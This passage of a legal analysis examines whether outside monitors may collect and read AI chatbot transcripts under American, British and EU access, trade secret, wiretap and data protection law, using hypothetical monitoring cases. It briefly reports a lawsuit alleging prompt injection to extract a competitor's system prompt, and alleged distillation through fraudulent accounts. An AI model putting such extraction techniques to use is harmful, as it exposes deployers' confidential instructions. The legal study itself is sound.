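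The hiQ ruling helps AI monitors only a little. Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ’s Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* stresses that the ruling covers public information, and that scraping behind a password can still break the Act. The ruling would probably protect a researcher who collects chats that users have posted on public web pages, but most other conversations with a leading model require an account or an API key. Later in 2022, the trial court also found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

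Using stolen credentials or breaking through a technical barrier is still a crime. Continuing after a personal ban is also legally risky. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), Power had Facebook users' permission to work through their accounts, but it continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA from then on, but said that breaching a website's terms is not enough by itself. A researcher who returns under a false name after OpenAI has banned her therefore faces much more legal risk than one who has breached a term without anyone objecting.

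### Who accesses the server when software does the copying

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a case that bears on browser extensions. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, then sued. In March a trial judge relied on Power Ventures to bar Perplexity's agents from the site. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she saw "strong evidence" of a violation, both in Perplexity's access after the letter and in its transfer of private user data to its servers.

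The appeals court lifted the ban because it thought the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. As Cooley explains, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using AI agents.

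An extension that a user installs to donate her chats works much the same way. It copies what her browser has already received and sends the copy to the researchers, whose computers never contact OpenAI's. If the Perplexity reasoning applies here, she is the one who accesses OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI has given her an account. The researchers arguably have a stronger case than Perplexity, because their extension doesn't click or buy anything.

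The judges limited their ruling to the CFAA and a similar California statute, and to the evidence at an early stage of the case. A company with more control over its software, or with servers that contact the website directly, might still count as accessing the site. The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, pointed out that the ruling may move the legal risk from the toolmaker to its users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported in September that the court had rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop the shopping.

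### The British test

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 17 defines access as unauthorised when the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent from anyone who has that right.

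British courts reached some of the same results before Van Buren. In 1997 the High Court cleared two police officers who had asked computer operators to look up cars for private reasons. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered a case involving an American Express employee who was allowed to see some customers' accounts but opened others. The Lords criticised part of the High Court's reasoning and held that permission to see one piece of data does not extend to other data of the same sort.

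The words "of the kind in question" give a developer's terms more influence over what counts as unauthorised access than American courts now allow. If Anthropic consents to people typing on its website but not to scripts, a prosecutor could argue that access by script is a different kind of access and therefore unauthorised. Britain has no equivalent of Sandvig to rule this out. The Act requires no minimum loss and, as originally passed, contains no defence for research. A researcher who honestly believed that she had permission would not be guilty, because the offence requires her to know that her access is unauthorised.

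None of this is a problem for a monitor who reads the travel agency's log with the agency's agreement. In Britain, the agency's consent is the relevant one because the agency controls access to its own log. In America, the relevant point is that neither the monitor nor the agency accesses the developer's computers to read the log.

### Why some claims over copied data have failed

Companies that cannot show unauthorised access often sue for breach of contract instead. Three judgments in California in 2024 went against social media companies that did this, each for a different reason.

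Meta lost to Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, because Meta's terms did not cover what Bright Data did. The National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access* mentions the January ruling that Bright Data had not violated the terms of Facebook and Instagram. The judge read those terms as governing people's use of the services through their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data was logged in when it copied public pages. The ruling is therefore little help to a customer who copies a model's replies while logged in.

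X, formerly Twitter, lost to Bright Data in May on a broader ground. Judge William Alsup held that federal copyright law overrode X's contract claims. Users kept the copyright in their posts and X had only a licence to use them, so letting X stop others from copying the posts by contract would have given it a private copyright. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* (2024) groups the decision with the 2022 Genius ruling and notes that many courts disagree with this approach to contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a fairly similar position to X, because they give up ownership of their models' replies and would also be using a contract to control text that belongs to somebody else.

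In November 2024 Alsup let X file a new complaint. MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024) reported that he limited it to Bright Data's access to the platform and again refused the claims about copying. According to Internet Cases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*, X alleged that the scraping had overloaded its servers, caused glitches and forced it to buy more capacity. Reading saved text puts no load on a developer's servers, whereas sending a million test prompts does, even if the sender pays for them through the API.

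The third case, X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), involves the defendant most like a monitor that publishes embarrassing results. CCDH, a non-profit group, had copied posts from X to study hate speech, and X blamed the group's reports for driving away advertisers. CCDH had an account and had therefore agreed to terms that prohibited scraping without consent, according to the order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. Judge Charles Breyer still dismissed the suit in March 2024. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* quotes his remark that X wanted "to have it both ways" by seeking damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. He also applied California's law against lawsuits that aim to suppress speech.

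X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing at which one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal still appears to be undecided. If Breyer's reasoning survives, Anthropic could close a critic's account under its clause on reputational harm, but would struggle to recover the cost of bad publicity from the critic.

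Developers have one more possible claim, under the American law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. Google tried it against SerpApi, a company that copies and resells Google's search results. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reported that a judge dismissed the complaint for now because Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the authority of the copyright owners. An AI developer that has transferred to its customers its rights in the model's replies would probably have the same problem.

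### Can an ordinary reply be a trade secret?

Under American federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European definition is similar. Taking a secret is unlawful only if it is done by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of confidence. The American statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means.

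An ordinary reply doesn't fit this definition of a secret, because the developer sends it to a customer who owns it and may publish it. For example, when Claude tells a traveller that her ticket is refundable, the reply contains no Anthropic secret, whether or not it is correct.

A very large collection of replies is harder to judge. In Compulife Software v. Newman (2020), a company's website gave free insurance quotes from its own database, and a hacker hired by a rival used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation, even though anybody could have looked up a single quote, because taking enough quotes amounted to taking the database. In 2024 the court upheld a judgment against the rival.

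Developers can make a similar argument about copying a model through distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* recounts Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies supposedly wanted its skill in reasoning, coding and acting as an agent, which no single reply would have given them. The analogy with a database of quotes is imperfect because a model generates its replies instead of retrieving stored ones. But using false accounts looks like misrepresentation, which would count as improper means.

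The travel agency's log differs on both counts, because the agency collected Claude's replies through ordinary paid use and its monitor does not reconstruct the model. The developer has no reason to object under trade secret law unless somebody uses the log to train a competing model.

Hidden reasoning and system prompts are much better candidates for trade secrets, because developers and deployers often withhold them and a competitor could learn from them. But some system prompts are public, such as the main instructions for Anthropic's own Claude apps, which it has published since 2024. The travel agency wrote the system prompt for its booking assistant, so if that prompt is a trade secret, it belongs to the agency.

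### Reading a reply and coaxing out a system prompt

OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI tool for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical use. Pathway then allegedly tried dozens of times to obtain the system prompt through prompt injection, which means writing inputs that lead a model to disregard its instructions. OpenEvidence claimed computer fraud, breach of contract, hacking to reach copyrighted material and theft of a trade secret.

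In June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information, and that prompt injection through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. The argument has some force, because the model had allegedly supplied the text in reply to typed questions. Discussing a related suit, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret.

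A model's prompt can probably be a trade secret in some circumstances. The law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret, and a company that restricts its service to doctors and instructs the model not to reveal its prompt has taken some. But models are well known to leak their prompts, so a company that relies on that instruction alone may not have done enough. The alleged false identity would make Pathway's position worse, because misrepresentation is improper even where reverse engineering is lawful.

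The court never ruled on any of this, because OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was suing separately, bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence may bring the claims again, and it planned to press them in the Doximity suit. Bloomberg Law reported in November that OpenEvidence had settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. By then, Doximity had asked the court to dismiss the case against it, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). The Pathway case does not settle whether a system prompt that a model reveals can be a trade secret, and the question remains open.

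A passive reader does none of the things that OpenEvidence complained about, since she adopts no false identity and writes no prompts, but she may still come across a secret. Suppose one of the agency's customers types something odd and the assistant replies with a page of confidential instructions that an outside software supplier wrote for the agency. The monitoring firm that finds this page in the log has not acquired it improperly, but under American law it can be liable for publishing or using a secret that it knows, or should know, it obtained by accident. The firm should tell its client about the leak and keep the text out of its public reports.

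### The European right to study software

European law goes further and gives people a right to observe software. Under Article 5(3) of the EU's Software Directive, a person with a right to use a copy of a program may "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" without the copyright owner's authorisation. The person must do this to work out the ideas and principles behind the program, and while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it in ways already permitted. Article 8 voids any contract term to the contrary.

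The leading case is SAS Institute v. World Programming, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012. SAS sells statistical software. World Programming bought a learning edition, studied how it behaved and wrote its own program to do the same things. It had no access to SAS's source code and did not decompile the program. SAS's licence allowed only non-production use, but the court held that licensed users may study a program even for a purpose outside the licence, as long as they do not infringe the owner's copyright. It also held that copyright protects the way a program is expressed but not what the program does.

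SAS also sued in North Carolina, where World Programming's European right to study the software did not apply. An appeals court upheld a finding that the same study had broken the licence and that World Programming had obtained the licence by fraud. The damages were $26 million, tripled to $79 million.

It is doubtful whether this right covers Claude or ChatGPT. Article 5(3) refers to a person "having a right to use a copy", and a customer who sends text to Amazon's or OpenAI's servers never receives a copy of the model. She could reply that the Directive requires a right to use a copy, not possession of one, and that she pays to use the copy on the server. The reference to "running" a program also supports her argument. But the SAS judgment concerned a licensee who had obtained a copy, and it is hard to say that a customer loads or stores a program that stays on another company's computer.

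A second problem is that a model consists largely of weights, and a set of numbers may not be a "computer program" in the Directive's sense, although the software that runs them clearly is. A customer who sends a prompt uses both the weights and the software, and the Court of Justice has not settled how to treat the combination.

Observing a model does not necessarily infringe copyright, even if the right in Article 5(3) doesn't apply. That right is an exception for people who would otherwise need permission to copy or run a program on their own machines. Someone who reads a transcript makes no copy of the model, so she doesn't need the exception. But she loses the protection of Article 8, which would have voided a contract term forbidding her to study how the model works. The developer's terms therefore matter more when a model runs over a network than when the customer has installed it.

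The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is a partial substitute for the Software Directive, which seems to require the observer to have a copy of the program. Article 3 treats it as lawful to acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object" that is available to the public, or that the observer lawfully possesses if no valid legal duty restricts her from acquiring the secret. A chatbot that anyone may sign up for is plausibly available to the public, so she may not need a copy, although a court would have to accept that an online service is a "product or object". But the Trade Secrets Directive gives her much weaker protection against her contract. It has no rule like Article 8 of the Software Directive, and its preamble accepts that parties may agree by contract to rule out reverse engineering.

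A downloaded open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, avoids most of these difficulties. If the travel agency ran Meta's Llama on its own server, it would have a copy and a licence to run it. To the extent that the model counts as a program, Article 5(3) would let the agency study it, and Article 8 would void a licence term that forbade this. The published weights could hardly be secret, and Meta could not complain of unauthorised access because the agency would be using only its own computer. If the agency rented the model from a cloud host instead, the host's access rules would apply again, but the weights would be no more secret.

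### The five cases under access and secrecy law

The travel agency in case A easily satisfies the second premise because it reads its own log on its own computer, the replies are not secret, and it wrote the system prompt.

In case B, the outside firm is equally safe if the agency sends it a copy. If the firm instead logs in to the developer's service with the agency's credentials, it runs a risk like the one Power Ventures ran, especially once the developer has told the firm to stop. The agency should also make the firm promise confidentiality before handing over any system prompts, because sharing them without such a promise could destroy their status as trade secrets.

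The research group in case C received files that users had lawfully obtained from OpenAI, so it accessed nothing without authorisation. But the files may contain other people's secrets. An engineer who donates her ChatGPT history may have pasted in her employer's unreleased code, which she has no right to give away. Researchers who know that a file contains such material should remove it, whether or not OpenAI consents to the research.

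Daily test prompts (case D) are authorised access as long as the researcher's account is open. Using a script in breach of the website's terms is probably not a crime in the US, but its legality is less certain in Britain. In both countries, it becomes legally dangerous after she has been personally banned. If she tries to extract hidden instructions, she also faces the unsettled legal questions raised by the OpenEvidence litigation.

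In case E, the chatbot developer's claim under the CFAA may be weak, since the extension copied text that the user's browser had already received. But the Perplexity ruling concerned software that carried out its users' instructions, and nobody had instructed Urban VPN Proxy to copy chats. The user has a stronger complaint. Her own computer is also a protected computer, and the extension took information from it that she had not knowingly agreed to give. The publisher would answer that she installed the extension and that its privacy policy disclosed the practice. She would also have to show $5,000 of loss, alone or together with other users, and in Van Buren the Supreme Court described loss in terms of technological harm such as damaged files, which an invasion of privacy does not cause. In Britain a prosecutor would not have to prove any loss, only that the publisher knew it lacked the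 user's consent.

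## Whose consent wiretap law requires

The argument's third premise was that any consent the law requires must come from the people in the conversation, not the developer. Wiretap laws are a good first test because they depend on who took part in a communication and who agreed to let someone else listen. They mostly support the premise, but California and Britain can require every participant's consent. If the company that runs a chatbot counts as a participant, an outsider who copies chats live may need its permission.

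### Interception and saved text

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* puts the maximum penalty at five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. Victims can also sue.

Courts generally do not treat reading a saved message as interception. In Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that intercepting a message means acquiring it during transmission. The travel agency's monitor may therefore be intercepting messages if it copies them on their way to the model, but not if it reads them in the previous night's log.

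Many monitors analyse a message within seconds, and courts differ on how much a plaintiff must show about when a communication was read. A hotel customer sued over technology from the company Sojern that could redirect data about website visitors in real time. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit Based on In Transit Requirement* (2025), the judge dismissed her California claim because that capability did not show that Sojern had read her communications in transit. A monitoring firm would be unwise to rely on that ruling if its software analyses each message as it arrives.

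### One person's consent under federal law

The U.S. Code (2023) lets a private person intercept a communication if she is a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand. Consent can be implied. The Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* gives the example of surveillance for institutional or personal protection that goes no further than necessary, when one of the people communicating has had notice of it.

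The travel agency is a party to its customers' chats, so under this rule it can let an outside firm copy the chats as they happen without asking the customers or Anthropic.

One party's consent is not enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or tort (a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy). The clearest example is a person who records a call to blackmail the other speaker. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued in a brief that this exception should be read narrowly, because Congress had blackmail and espionage in mind, and that the interception cannot itself be the crime or tort. Otherwise, a plaintiff could turn almost any objectionable recording into a federal case by calling it an invasion of privacy.

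People suing AI companies have tried a broader reading. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* describes a suit against Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings. The plaintiffs argue that Otter had a tortious purpose because it took participants' words to train its own models. If courts accept that theory, one person's consent will protect few vendors that train models on the conversations they record. But a firm that only checks whether the travel assistant invented refund rules has no such purpose.

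Federal law also exempts providers of communication services that intercept messages in the ordinary course of business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), a dental patient sued over RingCentral's telephone service, which transcribed and analysed her calls with AI. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the wiretap claim in January because RingCentral sold analysis as a central part of the service and training AI on the calls was at least incidental to that service. The ruling may not help a monitoring firm that provides no communication service and only receives a copy of the messages. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Heartland, which supplied the phone system to the clinic, was also a party to the calls.

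### Everyone's consent under California law

Under California's all-party consent rule, everyone in a conversation must agree before an outsider intercepts it. Section 631 of the state's Penal Code covers anyone who reads a communication in transit "without the consent of all parties". It also covers anyone who uses information obtained this way or helps someone else obtain it.

Section 632 prohibits recording a "confidential communication" without everyone's consent. A first offence carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632*. People whose privacy is violated can also sue under either section, generally for $5,000 per violation, so a class action over thousands of chats can be very expensive.

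Courts don't apply section 631 to someone who records her own conversation, because the other person already knows she is listening. Section 632 can apply to her, but only if a participant reasonably expected that nobody was overhearing or recording the conversation.

That expectation depends on the facts. In Swarts v. Home Depot (2023), a court found that a customer had no such expectation in an online chat about purchases and exchanges, which it contrasted with medical communications on a healthcare website. The customer's request to move her flight because her father is going into hospital falls somewhere between the two.

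In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 690, which limits private suits over websites and apps under provisions originally written for devices that log the numbers a telephone dials. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) confirms that the law does not affect private claims under sections 631 and 632, the old wiretap and recording provisions. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) observed that courts apply those provisions to online communications "somewhat awkwardly".

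### The company that supplies the software

Even if the travel agency may record its own chats, California courts disagree about whether it may hire another company to do so. Some treat the hired company as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder, and others treat it as a third party that needs everyone's consent.

Both sides draw on two older cases. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and later played the tape to others. The court found no violation of section 631. In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman asked somebody to listen secretly while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that he had a claim against the listener. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced listener hear it live.

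In Graham v. Noom (2021), the judge treated a software vendor as a tool, like a tape recorder. Noom, a weight-loss company, used FullStory's software to replay how visitors typed, clicked and scrolled on its website. FullStory held the data on its own servers, but nobody alleged that it used the data for itself, so the judge considered it an extension of Noom.

In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), another judge in the same district rejected that approach for similar software. He focused on whether the vendor could use the recordings for another purpose, not whether it had done so. He reasoned that section 631 separately prohibits the use of intercepted information, so requiring proof of use to establish the interception would make that prohibition redundant. Ribas also supports his reading, because the court there did not consider what the listener meant to do with what he heard.

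The capability test makes it much easier to sue AI companies. In Ambriz v. Google, callers to several businesses, including Verizon, alleged that Google's customer-service software had listened to their calls. The court dismissed an early version of the complaint but let an amended one proceed in February 2025. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that it was enough that Google had the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit. The ruling did not establish that Google had used the data that way.

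Judge Susan Illston followed the same approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). Eliza Taylor called Domino's to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card number to a voice assistant run by another company, ConverseNow. According to her complaint, ConverseNow stated on its website that it improved its system by processing millions of live conversations a month. Illston refused to dismiss the case, but she noted several decisions in favour of chat software companies that had used data only to benefit their clients.

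The capability test protects the customer better, because she cannot see what a vendor later does with her words. But it can also cover a company that uses them only to provide the service it was hired for, since almost any company that can read text could train a model on it. A promise not to train on the chats would clearly help under Graham, but may not be enough under Javier, because a company can still be capable of something it has promised not to do. A vendor would be safer if it gave the travel agency software to run on the agency's own computers and never received the chats.

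### What the 2026 cases have decided

Three suits described in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) show how plaintiffs are using these rules. In Thompson v. SoundHound AI, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant alleges that SoundHound's voice agent answered and transcribed her words, and that the company kept them to improve its models. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that the notice did not say that another company would receive the recording and use it for its own purposes.

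In Chamberlain v. Granola, the plaintiff objects to a meeting assistant that captures sound directly from a user's computer. Other people in the meeting see no sign of it unless the user turns on a notice. The plaintiff alleges that Granola trains on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans, and that people without accounts cannot opt out. The plaintiff also argues that violations of California's privacy law make Granola's purpose unlawful, so one person's consent cannot protect the company under federal law either.

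No court appears to have ruled on the main claims against SoundHound or Granola. In Thele v. Google, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on Gemini features that could read their emails, chats and meetings without their consent. The judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini read, or shown how this had harmed them. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had intercepted anything, and the plaintiffs have since filed an amended complaint.

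In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the federal and Californian wiretap claims against Otter.ai proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims with permission to amend, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter argued that it only provided a service for the meeting's host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that Otter had kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Otter can still win by disproving them.

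### Is the company behind the chatbot a party?

If a ChatGPT user lets a research group watch her chats live, federal law requires only her consent, but section 631 requires the consent of all parties. If OpenAI is one of them, it could refuse.

The case for treating OpenAI as a party is fairly strong, because the user knowingly types to its service and its computers answer. Inside Class Actions' *Courts Reject California Wiretap Claims Based on Website Chat Features* (2023) reports that courts at the time usually treated a website's operator as the intended recipient of what visitors typed into its chat window. Software writing the replies need not change this, since a company can take part in a call through an automated menu. California law also treats companies as persons under section 632.

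Developers have their own reason to want to be treated as parties to a conversation. Section 631 does not treat a party as eavesdropping on its own conversation, and under federal law a party's consent can protect someone else who intercepts it. OpenAI faces two federal suits alleging that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google. In one, Couture v. OpenAI, the company argues that the plaintiff consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If the court also treated OpenAI as a party, OpenAI's agreement to the tracking could defeat a federal wiretap claim even if the plaintiff had not consented, unless the purpose of the interception was criminal or tortious.

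The argument against treating OpenAI as a party starts from the law's purpose. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to protect the privacy of "the people of this state", which is a different interest from a company's wish to avoid outside scrutiny. A model has no private life, and nobody at OpenAI normally knows about a particular chat. A court might therefore see the chatbot as the user's tool, and the user as the only person whose confidence the law protects. This reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording, which refers to all parties and makes no exception for companies.

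Even if OpenAI is a party, it would struggle to stop the user from keeping her own copy. Section 631 doesn't apply to her because she is a party too. Under section 632, OpenAI would need to have reasonably expected that nobody was recording the chat, but ChatGPT normally saves the chat and lets her export it.

OpenAI would have a better argument against the research group that watches live, because the group resembles the listener in Ribas, whom one speaker had invited without telling the other. The group could avoid this problem by asking the user for her saved copy after the chat ends, since sharing a saved copy is much closer to repeating a conversation afterwards. If section 631 gives developers any veto, it probably covers live copying by outsiders.

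The developer's position is weaker when it supplies the model behind another company's assistant. The travel agency's customer thinks she is talking to the agency and may never have heard of Anthropic. ConverseNow argued that it was a party because its assistant had answered Taylor's call, but Illston rejected this at the pleading stage because Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was speaking to it. On that reasoning, someone monitoring the customer's chat would not need Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may even be an outsider that needs the customer's consent, if a court decides that it could use her words for its own purposes.

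Anthropic could reply that there are two communications, one between the customer and the agency and another between the agency's server and the model. Anthropic is more plausibly a party to the second, which includes the system prompt and tool calls that the customer never sees. A monitoring firm that copied this traffic live might then need Anthropic's consent in California. The firm could avoid the argument by using the agency's log instead.

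No court appears to have decided whether a developer can use an all-party rule to stop a user or deployer from sharing chats with a monitor. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, suggests the Otter ruling offers clues about pending claims over ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. But in those cases users object to what developers did with their chats, and a court could rule on that without deciding whether a developer may object to what users do.

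### Extensions that copy chats in secret

The browser extensions that Koi reported in December 2025 are a much clearer case. Urban VPN Proxy copied messages before the browser displayed them, which is close to the ordinary meaning of interception in transit. The extension's publisher was not a party to the chats, and no party had hired it to record them.

The publisher's main defence would be consent. A court might find that the prompt shown to newer users was enough to obtain their consent, but against earlier users the publisher would have to rely on a privacy policy that few people read. A ruling in August 2026 suggests how sceptical a judge might be, though it concerned a different kind of consent. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make its terms conspicuous enough to hold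 a user to a clause about where she could sue.

Federal wiretap law might not protect users whose chats are copied without their knowledge, because it requires only one party's consent. If OpenAI is a party to its users' chats, it could consent to the copying, which would give the publisher a defence unless the publisher had a criminal or tortious purpose. If the user agrees to the copying, the publisher does not need OpenAI's consent under federal law. California requires every party's consent, so OpenAI's consent alone would not be enough there.

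### The European and British rules

In the EU, Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit outsiders from tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without "the consent of the users concerned". The Directive defines a user as a natural person, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be users. The European rule therefore supports the third premise more directly than California's does.

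The rule covers public networks and communication services open to the public. A chatbot may not be such a service, because EU law defines messaging services mainly in terms of exchanges between people. The rule still protects a user's messages to ChatGPT while they travel over the internet, but once they reach the travel agency's server, the agency's duties come mostly from data protection law.

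Article 5(3) applies more directly to browser extensions. It requires consent, based on clear information, before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A VPN does not need a user's chatbot conversations to route her traffic, so the publisher in case E would need her consent even if nobody had tapped a network. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving part of this rule into the EU's general data protection law.

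Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offence to intercept a communication in the course of transmission without lawful authority. Consent from both the sender and the intended recipient is one source of that authority. As in California, a developer could argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and that live monitoring therefore requires its consent.

British law also defines transmission more broadly than American law does. It includes any time when the communications system is storing the message, even after it has arrived. The Court of Appeal read the previous law the same way in 2013, in a case about journalists who listened to other people's voicemails. A researcher who reads chats stored on a provider's system might therefore be intercepting them under British law, though normally not under US law. It would be hard to call it interception if the researcher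 instead read a file that the user had downloaded and handed over.

Regulations made in 2018 let British businesses record business-related communications on their own systems for certain purposes, such as checking compliance with rules and standards. The businesses must make all reasonable efforts to tell people who use those systems that their communications may be recorded.

### Notice and consent in practice

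In case A, the travel agency should tell customers before they type anything that it records chats and uses software to review them. The agency doesn't need wiretap consent to read the saved log, but in California, section 632 could apply to making the recording if a customer reasonably thought the chat was private. If the second model runs on another company's computers and checks messages live, the agency should treat that company as an outside vendor.

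In case B, the notice should also state that another company receives the chats, and why. Thompson's complaint against SoundHound shows the risk of saying only that a conversation "will be recorded". In California, the agency should get the customer's agreement before a live feed begins, for instance by requiring her to press a button to start the chat. Sending a copy of the log each night is safer than a live feed. The contract should also bar the monitoring firm from using the chats for its own products. Disclosing that the assistant is an AI is not enough, because, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, a company can meet every AI disclosure rule and still face a wiretap suit over what its vendor can do with the conversations.

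The research group in case C needs the consent of the person who donates the chats. If several people took part in a chat, the group should ask all of them or leave that chat out. Wiretap law does not require consent from the donor's father, because she only mentions him and he is not a party to the chat. If the group collects chats with an extension, the extension should let the donor choose from finished conversations and should not send messages to the group's server as she types.

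In case E, the publisher would have to ask each user, in a prompt separate from its general terms, whether it may copy their chatbot conversations and pass them to a marketing company. It would also have to ask existing users before an update turned the copying on. If it copied conversations live in California or Britain, it might also need the chatbot developer's permission.

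## What data protection law asks of the monitor

Data protection law gives a developer even less basis for vetoing monitoring than wiretap law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, not companies as such. Anthropic therefore cannot rely on the GDPR to stop someone from reading what Claude wrote. But the people in the text do have rights under it, so even a monitor that never contacts Anthropic needs a lawful reason for reading their words, and must explain what it is doing and delete what it no longer needs.

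Most of those duties are easiest to follow in case B, where the travel agency sends its traffic to an outside monitoring firm. Suppose the agency is in Lyon and the firm is in Chicago.

### Whose data a transcript contains

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The customer who wants to fly on Friday has given the agency her name, booking number and travel plans. She has also told the agency that her father is going into hospital, which is personal data about him if anyone can work out who he is. Any reply from the assistant about her booking is also personal data, even if the reply is wrong.

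Opinions can be personal data too. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises EDPS v SRB, a ruling about comments that shareholders of a failed Spanish bank had sent to an EU agency. The judges held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so a regulator does not have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish the link. A customer's comment that the airline's seats are dreadful is therefore personal data if somebody can identify her, even if she types nothing else. Anthropic could hardly use this reasoning to claim Claude's opinions as its own data, because the reasoning depends on the opinion expressing a person's thinking.

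A monitor also creates personal data. In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By analogy, if the monitoring software labels a chat "customer distressed, relative ill", the label is the customer's personal data and she can ask to see it.

### Who is responsible in case B

The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The travel agency is the controller because it chose both the purpose, which is to find out whether its assistant invents refund rules, and the method. The monitoring firm is its processor as long as it does only what the agency asks. Amazon, which runs the model for the agency, is normally a processor too.

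The agency needs a written contract with the monitoring firm. The contract must limit the firm to the agency's documented instructions. It must also require the firm to keep the chats secure and confidential, help the agency answer customers' requests, and delete or return the data when the work ends. The firm needs the agency's authorisation before it runs its checks on a model hosted by another company.

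Under these rules, the agency can appoint the Chicago firm as another processor without permission from Amazon or Anthropic. As processors themselves, Amazon and Anthropic would need the agency's authorisation to pass its customers' chats to further processors.

Developers are sometimes controllers themselves. OpenAI decides how to use the conversations that individuals have with ChatGPT, so it is the controller of its copy of them. That does not make it the controller of a copy that a user has downloaded.

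### Finding a lawful ground

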